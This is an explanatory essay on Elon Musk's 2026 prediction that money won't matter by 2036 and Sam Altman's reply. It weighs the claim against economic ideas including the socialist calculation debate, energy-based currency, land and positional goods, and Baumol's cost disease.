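# Will money still matter in 2036? Sam Altman's answer to Elon Musk

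## What did Altman and Musk say about money in ten years?

In July 2026 Elon Musk predicted that money would no longer matter by 2036, because artificial intelligence (AI) and robots would by then supply more goods and services than people could consume. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and SpaceX, a rocket company that now also builds AI. A week later Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a reporter that money would still matter in ten years and that AI would not magically solve wealth inequality. Altman answered in only a few sentences, but the disagreement raises old questions in economics, chiefly what people need money for once goods are cheap and who gains when machines do the work.

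### The interview in Texas

Musk made his prediction to Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, in a 90-minute interview for the magazine's programme The Insider. They met at a Tesla factory in Texas, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. The interview went online on Thursday 23 July 2026 and drew hostile articles, including Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*.

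Musk brought up the future of money himself. In a machine transcript on the site Cockatoo, Beddoes asks how his companies will make a profit, since people buy the shares expecting one, and whether he will sell robots. Musk answers with "another prediction", the one about 2036. *Musk ogłasza koniec pracy i pieniędzy. To byłby koniec świata, jaki znamy*, in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, recounts that Beddoes laughed and joked that the investors who had just bought SpaceX shares might disagree. Musk stood by his prediction, saying that people want money for goods and services and asking what they would need it for once machines supplied more than anyone could use.

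Musk's wording is well documented. The Economist posted a clip on 25 July with the quotation "Money won't matter in 2036", and The Poke's *Elon Musk confidently predicted that ‘money won’t matter in 2036’* (2026) reprinted the post along with jokes about it. Several people joked about Musk's own pursuit of money, and one recalled that he had gone to court over an enormous pay package. His pursuit of money has no bearing on whether he is right about 2036, though the criticism may be fair.

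The quick answer to an awkward question about profits should carry more weight than it might seem, because Musk had said much the same before. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis once asked him whether money was really starting to lose its value just as Musk became a multi-trillionaire. "Yeah, pretty much," Musk replied. Fortune (2026) recalled the exchange in June, when SpaceX listed its shares on the stock market.

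### The reply on Capitol Hill

The celebrity news site TMZ questioned Altman on Capitol Hill on 30 July 2026. He was in Washington to meet lawmakers and Trump administration officials about AI policy, cybersecurity and OpenAI's upcoming models. The reporter first asked for the odds that AI wipes out humanity. Altman called them "very low" and refused to give a number or a range. The reporter then asked whether Musk was right that money would not matter in ten years because AI would make everything abundant. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) appeared that afternoon with a video, but its text only paraphrases his reply.

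The Indian newspaper Financial Express has the fullest English wording of Altman's answer. "Clearly I think money will still matter in 10 years," he said. He named "concentration of power, concentration of wealth" as one of his greatest concerns about AI. He also expected AI to make "a lot of things much cheaper and better", which he welcomed, and gave the example that "you don't have to buy a car". He did not explain the example, but presumably he meant that driverless taxis would make rides cheap. Still, he saw "many reasons to think that it won't just magically solve wealth inequality".

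Other outlets shortened Altman's remarks in ways that shift the emphasis. GMX's *Sam Altman* leaves out the sentence about money, so Altman seems to have talked only about inequality. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia*, which took its quotations from SME Futures, keeps that sentence but quotes nothing from him about cheaper goods, so he seems gloomier than in TMZ's footage.

IBTimes UK also attributes to Altman the argument that ownership, property rights and corporate control survive when production gets cheaper, and that whoever owns the machines captures the gains. The argument is serious and Altman may well accept it, but it appears nowhere in his quoted remarks and is the outlet's interpretation. TMZ's closing quip that the rich will get richer is also the outlet's own comment.

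Altman's reply contains little without the interpretations added to it. He gave none of his "many reasons", proposed no policy, and discussed nothing beyond the ten years he was asked about. His economic views have to be drawn from what he said on other occasions, and quotations from those should be identified as such.

### Did Altman answer Musk a second time in October?

On 20 October 2026, Musk returned to the subject in a conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson on the podcast The Builders. He said there would still be a currency, but people would measure it in watts and tonnes, and conventional currency would stop mattering. This account comes from the German financial site finanzen.net (Zoller, 2026, *Bitcoin*).

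The next day, two Russian outlets contrasted Altman's comment with Musk's new statement. Lenta.ru's *С Маском не согласились по поводу потери деньгами значимости* (2026) presented Altman as disagreeing with the idea of watts and tonnes, and credited his comment to TMZ DC. BFM.ru's *Илон Маск* (2026) drew the same contrast 15 minutes later.

Altman had probably not spoken again. The phrases that Lenta.ru quotes in Russian match his July reply one by one: money will still matter in ten years, the worry is concentration of power and wealth, and the technology will not magically solve inequality. "Ten years" is a natural answer to a prediction about 2036 but an odd one to the podcast, where Musk, according to Finance.ua's *Традиційні гроші зникнуть*, gave no date for his scenario. Lenta.ru's credit also links to the general page of TMZ DC rather than a particular item, and the July video came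 out under that same label.

Lenta.ru quotes Altman as hoping for "much greater prosperity and real abundance". The English reports do not quote those words, which might suggest a new interview. However, Financial Express paraphrases the same thought in its account of the July reply, so the line most likely comes from the same video. No TMZ report of an October conversation has come to light, so a second remark is possible but unlikely. It is safer to treat everything Altman told TMZ on the matter as an answer to the July prediction, since there is no evidence that he was giving an opinion on watts.

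### The two men and their interests

Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI, and Musk was one of its biggest early donors. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company, accusing them of "stealing a charity" by turning a nonprofit into a business. Financial Express reports that in May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a jury unanimously rejected his claims because he had brought them too late, and that Musk has vowed to appeal. Since then, Musk has told The Economist that the two might have to set aside their differences for the good of the world. In early October Altman called Musk a "bully" but said he would "of course" still work with him (Welch, 2026, *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a ‘Bully’*).

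Both men profit when the public believes in AI. Tesla is building humanoid robots and SpaceX is developing AI systems, so predicting that robots will create abundance also gives people a reason to buy shares in Musk's companies. The Economist observed that Musk's optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". Altman's interest is less direct. He holds no shares in OpenAI, and he explained why to Vanity Fair in remarks covered by Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*. But he leads the company, and the advocacy group Revolving Door Project lists more than a dozen startups he has backed, many of them in AI, and cites a Forbes estimate that he is worth $3.4 billion.

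This is a reason to discount confidence on both sides, though it doesn't show who is right. Altman was in Washington to talk to politicians, and he risked little by voicing a worry about concentrated wealth there.

### Where they agree and where they part

Both men expect AI and robots to make many things much cheaper. They part over whether money therefore stops mattering, and over who gains.

Whether Altman or Musk is right about money depends a good deal on what "matter" means. If a household gets its food and transport for almost nothing but still pays rent, money matters less to it than before, but still matters. That case is consistent with Altman's statement but not with Musk's, at least if he meant it literally, and The Economist took him to mean that money would become "meaningless". Altman also spoke only about the next ten years, so somebody who expected money to fade away by 2100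 could still agree with him.

Altman and Musk disagree less about who will gain from AI than the headlines suggest. Musk promised "incredible abundance for all", as GMX quotes him, which assumes that the gains will be widely shared. But he also told The Economist that people without jobs might need large-scale redistribution, and that governments should simply send out cheques. So when Altman says that AI won't "magically" solve inequality, he doesn't quite contradict what Musk said in that interview. They disagree about how hard the sharing will be. Musk treats it as close to an administrative detail once output is large enough, whereas Altman counts it among his greatest concerns.

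### Money, wealth and prices

To judge between them one needs a few distinctions that everyday talk about money tends to blur.

Economists usually say that money serves as a means of payment, a unit for stating prices, and a store of value. A worker uses it as a means of payment when she buys a $4 loaf on payday, as a unit for stating prices when she notices that the shop next door charges $5, and as a store of value when she leaves the rest of her wages in the bank for next month's rent. Different currencies can serve different functions. In countries with very high inflation, sellers often quote the price of a flat in dollars while shoppers still buy bread with local notes.

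Musk's two statements are about different things. In July he was talking mainly about payment, and his point was that nobody needs to pay for what is in unlimited supply. In October he was talking about the unit of currency, and he expected some currency to survive. The Greek site newmoney's *Έλον Μασκ* points out a problem with the October statement. A watt measures power and a tonne measures mass, but a thing's worth also depends on how scarce it is, how useful it is and how many people want it. A tonne of saffron weighs the same as a tonne of gravel but is worth far more. Any currency of watts and tonnes would still need a way to compare them, which prices provide now.

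Income is what a person receives over a period, such as a monthly wage, and wealth is what a person owns, minus debts. A nurse on a good salary who rents her flat and has no savings has a decent income but almost no wealth. Her retired neighbour, with a small pension and a paid-off house, has a low income but much more wealth. Neither income nor wealth is the same as money, since most large fortunes consist of shares and property. Musk told Diamandis that his own fortune was ownership of companies and was "not, like, sitting in the bank account", as quoted by IBTimes UK. It can therefore change with share prices even if nobody pays him anything. SpaceX's value rose to $2.6 trillion in the days after its listing and had dropped to $1.6 trillion by the time of the Economist interview.

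Altman spoke of *wealth* inequality. Cheaper goods make the nurse's salary go further, but they do not give her a house or a share in anything. Shares can also confer control, which cheaper goods cannot provide. According to Finance.ua, Musk says he keeps his stakes in Tesla and SpaceX because he wants to go on controlling both companies. That may be why Altman mentioned power and wealth together, though he did not elaborate.

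Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit of something. Suppose a bakery spends $1,000 a day on rent, ovens and staff, plus 50 cents on flour and electricity for each loaf. If it bakes 1,000 loaves, each costs $1.50 on average, but one more would cost only 50 cents. The gap is far wider for a film, where the first copy may cost $100 million and sending it to one more viewer costs a tiny fraction of a cent. IBTimes UK sums up Musk's case as production at close to zero marginal cost, which is the outlet's phrase but fits what he described. Even then, the price may not be close to zero. Streaming services, for example, charge a monthly fee for films that cost them almost nothing to send. How far a price falls towards marginal cost depends largely on whether a competitor can offer the same thing for less.

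Finally, the general price level can change while relative prices stay the same. Suppose a tenant earns $2,000 a month, pays $1,000 in rent and buys bread at $4 a loaf. If every price and wage halves, the price level falls by half, but his wage still buys 500 loaves and rent still takes half of it. Debts, however, become harder to repay, because the amount owed does not fall with prices. Economists call a sustained fall in the price level deflation, and Musk expects it to become a bigger problem than inflation.

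Now suppose instead that robots cut the price of bread from $4 to $1 and nothing else changes. A tenant who buys 100 loaves a month used to spend $1,400 on bread and rent together, and now spends $1,100. The price level, measured on those two items, has dropped by about a fifth. The rent is still $1,000, but that now equals 1,000 loaves instead of 250, so the flat is four times as expensive measured in bread. A fall in the overall price level can completely hide this change in relative prices. Altman's phrase "a lot of things" allows for exceptions like this flat, but Musk included housing when he listed for Beddoes the goods that would become too plentiful to need paying for.

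## Why does Musk think abundance would end the need for money?

Musk reasons from production to money. An economy, he told Beddoes, is the production of goods and the provision of services, and he thinks the rest follows once machines can do both without people. The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) contains the whole argument in about two minutes of conversation. It has four steps:

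1. AI supplies the intelligence and humanoid robots supply the hands. With vast numbers of robots, the supply of workers no longer limits output, and the result is what Musk calls a "quasi-infinite economy".
2. The machines then produce more goods and services than people could possibly consume.
3. People want money only for goods and services. Musk's examples are food, housing, transport and entertainment.
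4. Since everyone can have more of these than they can use, nobody needs money.

Musk hedged this in two ways. Until the machines arrive, he said, "you'll need money, sure". He seems to mean it, because *Za deset let už peníze nebudou potřeba, tvrdí Musk* (iDNES.cz) reports that he launched a payment service called X Money in the United States shortly after the interview. He also assumed that no catastrophe intervenes. Cockatoo's machine transcript gives his example as a "massive global pandemic", but *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a second transcript on CEOInterviews.AI, gives it as a thermonuclear war. The second version is more likely, since he goes on to say "assuming that there's not World War III".

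Much of the argument depends on step 2. In support of it, Musk told Isaacson that "there's a limit to what any single human can consume," according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Trillions Mean a 'Resource Allocation Problem'*. He had made the same point in November 2025 to Nikhil Kamath, an Indian stockbroker who hosts the podcast People by WTF. Kamath brought up the old economic idea that each extra unit of a good is worth less to its owner than the one before, and Musk agreed that nobody wants ten marshmallows.

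That is true of marshmallows and probably of most individual goods, but it doesn't follow that people run out of wants. Someone who has eaten enough may still want a bigger kitchen, and then perhaps a private observatory. Kamath also asked what people would compete for if everyone had enough, given that they measure themselves against each other. Musk said he was "not exactly sure", because nobody can see past the point at which AI overtakes humans. His answer was candid, but it leaves step 2 incomplete.

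### Earlier versions of the argument

Musk also gave Kamath an argument based on labour rather than appetite. In The Singju Post's (2025) transcript, he calls money a "database for labor allocation". On this view, a wage gets one person to do what another wants done, and a bank balance records how much work its owner can still buy. His example was a castaway on a desert island whose trillion dollars are useless because there is nobody to hire. He concluded that if robots do all the work, there is no human labour left to allocate and money loses its purpose.

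The island is an odd example for someone predicting abundance, because the castaway's dollars are useless when there is nothing to buy, and he is desperately poor. He still has to decide whether to spend the afternoon fishing or mending the roof, as Musk more or less admitted when he added that "you just allocate yourself". So scarcity can outlast money. Money also allocates more than labour. A builder who pays for a plot and a truckload of steel is outbidding other people who wanted them, and would still be doing so if robots did all the building.

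Musk then described how AI and robots might mine raw materials, turn them into chips and solar panels, and use those to make more robots. Once they can complete that cycle without buying anything from people, he said, "you decouple from the monetary system".

Musk told Kamath only that money would disappear in the "long term", although he expected work to become optional in less than 20 years. In January 2026 he said on Diamandis's podcast that saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away was pointless because "it won't matter" (Fortune, 2026). By June he was telling Diamandis that AI and robots would "run out of things to do for humans" and that money would stop being relevant "at some point in the future". The quotations are in Rogelberg (2026), *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’*.

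The date of 2036 came six weeks later, in the Economist interview. Musk and Isaacson recorded their October podcast in early August, according to Mint's *Will it come true?*, so it followed the July prediction by about two weeks. In the podcast, Musk talked about his descendants a few generations from now, "if money still matters, which I don't think it will". The "if" suggests he wasn't certain that money would be irrelevant in ten years.

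Musk told both Kamath and Beddoes that the Culture novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks give the best picture of this future. The Culture is a civilisation spread across the galaxy, in which superintelligent AIs called Minds run everything important and people have whatever they want without paying. A saying in Banks's novella *The State of the Art* is that money is a sign of poverty. Beddoes, who had started the books because of Musk, told him she didn't find that future very appealing because humans have so little agency in it. Musk replied that they do have it, "in their small way."

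Beddoes also pointed out that Banks was a socialist, and Musk said he was not sure he would entirely agree. But Banks explicitly argued in his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) that a planned economy can be more productive than a market, and the Culture he imagined has no money because the Minds do the planning. Even so, in the novel *Look to Windward* (2000), so many people want to attend one concert in person that they start trading favours for tickets, which comes close to reinventing money. A novelist can simply decide that planning by machines works, so the novels are not evidence that it would. But they do make clear that somebody or something has to decide what the machines make, which Musk's four steps leave out.

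### What "money won't matter" could mean

The prediction has at least three readings, and Musk's argument supports them to different degrees.

**Currency disappears.** Nobody pays for anything, and neither shops nor factories use prices.

Basic needs such as food, clothes and transport become about as cheap as tap water is now in a rich city, but people still pay for other things.

**Income stops affecting how people live.** A cleaner and a banker can choose from the same homes, doctors and holidays.

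Musk has to assume the least to conclude that basics will be nearly free. Step 1 is almost enough, because bread doesn't have to be in unlimited supply, as long as it is cheap to make and producers compete on price. Housing is the doubtful item on his list, since robots can build a flat but can't make more land in the middle of a city.

For income to stop affecting how people live, step 2 has to hold fully for every good that people care about. Even one exception could be enough for income to still matter, such as a house by the sea that a banker can have and a cleaner cannot. The goods also have to reach everyone, which large output does not guarantee. The world already grows enough food for its whole population, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry.

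Musk's prediction that currency will disappear depends on step 3, that people want money only for goods and services, and Musk himself gave the best evidence against it. He told Isaacson that going from $1 billion to $10 billion doesn't give anyone ten times more stuff. "It actually means you've got a resource allocation problem." By this account, the very rich have all the goods they can use, and their money matters because it lets them decide what other people and machines will do. Money could still be useful for that if abundance gave everyone all the goods they could use.

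In his reply to TMZ, Altman disputed the idea that income will stop affecting how people live. He expected many things to become much cheaper, which is consistent with basics being nearly free. He did not discuss currency itself, though his statement that money will still matter implies that people will go on using some kind of money. Everything he said would still be true if people in 2036 paid in kilowatt-hours and the rich still outbid the poor for the best homes. His stated worry was who will have the wealth and the power.

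Musk probably means more than cheap basics, since he said robots would provide more than "any human could possibly consume". But he is not consistent about this. In the same interview he wanted the Treasury to send people cheques, which would be pointless if nothing cost money.

### Who decides where the steel goes?

Even if consumer goods become almost free, somebody still has to choose between uses of the steel, land, electricity and chips that go into making them, and Musk knows that some of these are scarce. He told Beddoes that, outside China, manufacturers make AI chips faster than new electricity comes online to run them. He expects data centres in space to solve that, and then chips to become the bottleneck again. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, he complained about how hard it is to build power plants and how slowly utilities work. Robots may well remove these shortages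 within ten years, but his forecast about chips suggests that removing one bottleneck tends to expose another.

Suppose a city has 1,000 tonnes of steel and robots that work for nothing. A home takes 10 tonnes and a tram takes 40, so each tram uses steel that could have built four homes. The city should build trams if its residents would give up five homes for one, but homes if they would give up only three. This is easy to work out when steel is the only scarce material. But homes also need land and copper, trams need motors and electricity, and each of those has thousands of other uses, so the city needs a common unit to compare them all.

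The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises based a famous argument on this problem in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He was answering socialists such as Otto Neurath, who had seen governments direct whole industries during the First World War and thought a peacetime economy could plan in physical quantities, without money. Mises asked how such an economy would decide whether to build a railway. The railway would save labour and fuel but use up iron, coal and machinery, and no one can subtract tonnes of iron from hours of work. Businesses can compare them because each has a price, set by owners buying and selling. Mises argued that if the state owned all the mines and machines, nobody would trade them, so they would have no real prices and planners would have to guess.

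Friedrich Hayek, who had belonged to Mises's circle in Vienna, argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that prices let people act on facts they don't know themselves. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to something else, though hardly any of them know what happened. According to Hayek, the facts that matter are scattered among people who each know a little about their own time and place. A shipper knows about a half-empty boat, and an estate agent knows about a flat that will soon be free. No central office could gather all that before it went out of date.

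Most economists think the Soviet Union partly proved Mises and Hayek right. But Soviet planners worked with paper forms and, later, slow computers, which leaves open whether the argument would hold against a superintelligent AI.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought even early computers could do the market's calculations. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he called the market a calculating device from before the electronic age and said he would now put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He was far too optimistic about the computers of the 1960s, but the difficulty of the calculations is a weak objection to planning by AI in 2036. Much of the scattered knowledge Hayek described would also be easier to collect in Musk's world than it was in 1945. If robots run the ships and the mines, the facts about the half-empty boat are already in a machine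 that can pass them on.

Allocation without payment also has a precedent. Ronald Coase noted in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that inside a company, managers move people and materials by giving instructions. If a single company owned Musk's loop of mines, chip plants and robot factories, nobody within it would have to pay anybody else. But companies still rely on outside prices. A carmaker that wastes steel loses profit because it bought the steel on a market. If the loop grew until there was no market outside it, the company would lose that check on waste.

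An AI planner could supply a substitute. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician who later shared the Nobel prize in economics, worked out that the best plan for using limited resources also gives a number for each resource, showing how much more the plan could achieve with one extra unit of it. Economists call these numbers shadow prices. If the residents of the city value a tram as much as five homes, the best plan turns all the steel into trams, and one more tonne of steel would be worth an eighth of a home. The planner can use that figure to decide whether to melt down an old bridge, without any resident having to see it.

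So Mises was right that a planner needs something like prices, but that doesn't mean people need money. This strengthens Musk's case considerably. It is harder to explain how the planner would learn that a tram is worth five homes. Today people show how much they value things by what they give up for them. If everything is free, people give up nothing by asking, so residents who want a tram have good reason to say it is worth fifty homes. An AI that watched how people spend their time and how long they are willing to queue could probably estimate these values quite well. But somebody would still have to decide how much each person's wishes should count, because even accurate predictions wouldn't determine that.

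One fair solution would be to give everyone the same number of points and let them bid. Google tried something similar with its engineers. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely et al., 2009) describes an internal auction in which teams bid for computing capacity, and some of them moved from crowded data centres to emptier ones when they saw the prices. Google found the auction useful even though it owned all the machines and could measure exactly how busy they were. But points that people receive, budget and spend on scarce things do most of what money does. Tomáš Prouza, an economist iDNES.cz asked about Musk's prediction, expects that people will always need "something like money" to decide who gets the things that stay scarce.

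The number of planners also matters. If AIs with different owners control different mines and factories, they will need things from each other and terms on which to trade. Money becomes unnecessary throughout the economy only if one system, or several that share all their goals, controls nearly everything. Musk has spoken openly about AI control, telling Beddoes that humans are unlikely to be in charge in ten years, and IBTimes UK reports that he doubts even the wealthy will ultimately control the AIs. Altman named concentration of power as one of his greatest fears, so a moneyless world of this kind would alarm him.

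Musk's prediction is more plausible if it is only about daily life. When something costs very little, charging for it can be more trouble than it is worth. Nobody pays per email, although the companies that carry email buy cables, servers and electricity at market prices. If many more goods could be provided this way, households might rarely think about money, while machines settled large bills with each other in the background. "Money won't matter" would then be a forgivable exaggeration.

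### Could energy replace money?

Musk has a second idea about the future of money that is hard to reconcile with the first. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, he said that there might be no money at all, or money measured in watts, according to UNN's *Elon Musk predicts the disappearance of traditional money*. In February 2026 he posted on X that the future system would not use dollars, "Just mass and energy", as reproduced in Ekonomim's *Elon Musk’tan çarpıcı iddia*. In June he wrote that "Mass & energy will take the place of dollars", as quoted in Business Today's *'Just 1 millionth of the Sun's power'*. By the time he recorded the podcast with Isaacson in August, he had been talking about watts for about nine months and about mass for about six.

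If people pay for bread in units of energy and the baker sets her prices in them, then energy is money. Only the unit has changed, much as it would if a government went back to defining its currency as a weight of gold. Musk's reason for liking energy is also similar to the usual case for gold. "You can't legislate energy," he told Kamath, meaning that a government can't create more of it by passing a law, as it can with dollars. Even if that is a good reason to adopt a different kind of money, it doesn't show that money will stop mattering.

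Watts would make a strange currency in any case, because a watt is a rate, like litres per minute. Households buy amounts of energy, usually measured in kilowatt-hours. A 1-kilowatt heater running for a day uses 24 of them. Someone who owned "one kilowatt" indefinitely would own something like a small piece of a power station, which is closer to wealth than to cash. Kilowatt-hours would work better, but their value depends on when and where they are delivered. On a sunny afternoon, producers in some markets pay to get rid of electricity, whereas on a still winter evening it can be very expensive. An energy currency would have to specify when and where its holders could collect.

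Musk's choice of units makes some sense. If robots do all the work and also build the robots, wages drop out of the cost of most goods, leaving mostly energy and raw materials. Prices would then follow energy costs more closely than they do today, but they would not match them. In 1920, Mises rejected a socialist proposal to value goods by the hours of work they took, because two products can take the same number of hours while one uses up more of a scarce material. Valuing goods by energy has the same flaw. If two heaters each take 100 kilowatt-hours to make, but one contains twice as much copper, pricing them by energy alone makes them cost the same and gives buyers no reason to save copper. Adding tonnes as a second unit doesn't help, since weight is no guide to value either, as with the saffron and the gravel.

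Kamath immediately raised another difficulty. If satellites collect more solar power than anyone can use, he asked, wouldn't energy be free too, and so unable to store wealth? Musk answered that nobody can really store wealth, only "accumulate numbers" that influence what other people do. His answer avoids the problem, which is that a currency has to be scarce or nobody will give up anything to get it. Practically free energy therefore couldn't serve as money. If energy stays scarce enough to do so, the quasi-infinite economy has a limit after all, and people with more energy can have more of other things.

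Engineers proposed energy money long before Musk. According to GSMinfo's *Гроші втратять значення, а валютою стануть кіловати*, the Technocracy movement wanted to replace money with "energy certificates" in the 1930s, but the system never worked in practice. The movement, led by the American Howard Scott, was briefly popular during the Great Depression. Its members believed that machines could already produce plenty for everyone but that the price system prevented it, so they wanted engineers to run the economy. Musk's maternal grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, was prominent in the Canadian branch, although Musk credits Banks for his ideas.

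The certificates would have worked differently from anything Musk has described. Engineers would add up the energy available to the whole continent for a fixed period, set aside what industry and public services needed, and divide the rest equally among all adults. Goods would be priced by the energy used to make them. Each certificate would be valid only for the person named on it and would lapse at the end of the period, so nobody could save it, lend it or give it away. Shops would cancel it at the sale instead of spending it again, which made it more like a ration book than cash. People would still have had a budget and looked at prices, but they couldn't have built up a fortune.

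Those restrictions were central to the Technocrats' plan, because they were meant to stop anyone from using purchasing power to control others. Musk has proposed no such limits. OKDIARIO's *Elon Musk predice el fin del dólar y del euro* points out that he did not describe a complete monetary system. If people can trade and save his units of energy, whoever owns the solar panels and the satellites will be rich in the new currency too.

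By "energy is the true currency", Musk may mean only that energy limits what a civilisation can do. When he spoke to Kamath, he went straight from currency to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much of the energy of their planet, star or galaxy they use. This looser claim could well be right, but we can't infer from it how people in 2036 will pay their rent.

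## What would still be scarce if machines made most goods?

A few days before he answered Musk, Altman explained why technology had never delivered the four-hour workweek and why he didn't expect AI to deliver it either. "We always want more," he said, according to Thubron, in *Sam Altman says AI won't shorten the workweek*. He called it "a relative game", since people care a great deal about how they compare with others. If he is right, it is hard to see how abundance could end the need for money. He was speaking on Relentless, Ti Morse's podcast of interviews with entrepreneurs, in an episode released on 25 July 2026. He had made a similar point to the video journalist Cleo Abram in August 2025, saying that people who get new tools tend to work harder and expect more, according to The Singju Post's transcript.

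Altman did not connect these remarks to Musk's prediction, but they could supply one of the "many reasons" he left out of his reply to TMZ. Musk has an easy answer to the idea that people keep thinking of new things to want, because robots can make those things too. The idea that people compare themselves with others is a bigger problem for him, because no number of robots can satisfy two neighbours who each want a larger house than the other.

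Money would still matter only if people could buy some of the things they compete for. But people compete for chess titles and for the affection of a particular person, and neither is for sale. So Altman's argument depends on there being goods that money can buy but machines can't make more of.

### Land, status and human company

Land is the most obvious example, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also gives it. Nobody can add land within ten minutes' walk of a particular park, although the world has plenty of empty land and the Dutch have made more.

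Suppose a house costs $300,000 to build anywhere, but a plot for it costs $20,000 in a remote town and $700,000 in the middle of a city. If robots build the house for free, the total price in the town falls by 94%, from $320,000 to $20,000. In the city it falls by only 30%, from $1 million to $700,000, and buyers may push it back up if they use their savings to outbid each other for the plot. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger collected house prices in 14 rich countries back to 1870 for *No Price Like Home* (2017), and attributed about 80% of the rise in prices since the Second World War to land.

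Location overlaps with what the economist Fred Hirsch called positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). People value these because others have less of them or cannot have them. Hirsch compared the competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. A degree, for instance, helps a job applicant stand out only while other applicants lack one. If AI tutors gave everybody an excellent education, people would benefit from knowing more, but the number of places at the top of the queue for jobs would stay the same.

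Some positional goods are scarce because the seller wants them to be, so cheaper production wouldn't make them abundant. A luxury watchmaker could probably make ten times as many watches today, but the watches would then lose much of their appeal.

People also value some services partly because a person provides them. Altman's example on the podcast was home cooking, which he expects people to keep valuing even when machines can do it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Secretly We're Going to Be Happy'*. But families mostly cook for each other for free, so a live concert is a better example of a need for money. Recorded music costs almost nothing, yet fans pay hundreds of dollars to be in the same arena as a famous singer, who can only be in one arena at a time.

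Human company in general might become less scarce in Musk's world. If work is optional, millions of people will have time to sing, cook or teach, and many will do it for pleasure. But the time of particular people would stay scarce.

### How much do people care about relative standing?

The best-known test of Altman's "relative game" is a survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, *Is More Always Better?* (1998). They asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In the first, they earned $50,000 a year and other people earned $25,000. In the second, they earned $100,000 and other people earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both, so respondents could buy twice as much in the second world, but about half chose the first.

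Respondents cared even more about relative standing when the question was about attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, and much less when it was about holidays. This weakens the case for using the survey to argue that money will still matter, since money buys attractiveness and praise only indirectly.

A larger survey of 1,552 adults in Germany asked similar questions and found a weaker effect (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024, *Revisiting Positional Choice*). Respondents could choose €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, choose €4,000 while others had €6,000, or say they had no preference. Only 32.8% chose the lower income that put them ahead of others, although it meant giving up a quarter of their income rather than half. More people chose the higher income. Respondents who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose being ahead, which suggests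 that the question measures what it is meant to.

Behringer and colleagues also found some evidence that people satisfied with their income were more likely to choose being ahead. The link was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. If it is real, people may care more about relative standing as their other needs are met, which would weaken Musk's argument.

In *Is the positional bias an artefact?*, Celse (2012) repeated Solnick and Hemenway's study with an extra option for people who preferred equality, and most chose it. He concluded that they had mistaken a dislike of inequality for a desire to be ahead. If he is right, Altman is wrong about why people compare themselves with others, but the finding doesn't help Musk much, because people who want equality still care what others have, and greater output alone won't provide equality.

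These choices were all hypothetical, and people may behave differently with real money. But Altman's argument doesn't require everyone to be competitive. If a town has 100 seafront flats, their price depends on the people willing to pay most for them, and competition among even a third of the population would be more than enough to keep it high.

### Why the slow parts take over

A service can also become relatively expensive just because machines raise productivity faster elsewhere. William Baumol noticed this in the 1960s while studying the finances of theatres and orchestras with William Bowen. A string quartet still needs four players, and a piece by Beethoven takes as long to play as it did in his lifetime.

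Suppose a potter and a violinist both earn $20 an hour. The potter makes 10 cups an hour, so each cup costs $2 in wages. Then better machinery lets him make 100 an hour, and his wage rises to $200 while cups stay at $2. The violinist plays no faster, but the orchestra now has to offer her about $200 too, or she will leave to make cups. An hour of her playing used to cost as much as 10 cups and now costs as much as 100.

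Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, although nobody in the example is worse off. The potter can still buy an hour of music with an hour's work, and can buy ten times as many cups. But the violinist's wage rises only because she could leave for a better-paid job making cups. If robots make the cups without any potters, that job is gone and her wage has no such reason to rise. Baumol's argument therefore explains the past better than it would explain an economy where robots do almost all the work.

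Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, production consists of many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. Automated tasks get cheaper and make up a shrinking share of total spending, so growth increasingly depends on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, now calls those tasks weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because a single kind of rubber seal failed in the cold, however good its other parts were.

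Computers provide some of the best evidence. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that the share of US business income paid for computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Businesses used far more computing, but its price fell faster than its use grew. We would expect this if computing is only a limited substitute for everything else a business needs.

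Jones and Tonetti also estimated that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for new tasks, productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023. The figure is rough because they relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated and when. Still, it shows why Musk considers humanoid robots so important. Better software helps mainly with tasks that computers already do, while a robot with hands could take over many of the others.

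Jones (2026) agrees in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the limit can disappear, and says growth will accelerate once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* also allowed for explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds the same possibility in standard growth models when AI can replace people in most or all tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps disagree largely because economists expect weak links to be serious constraints. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will happen sooner than Jones expects.

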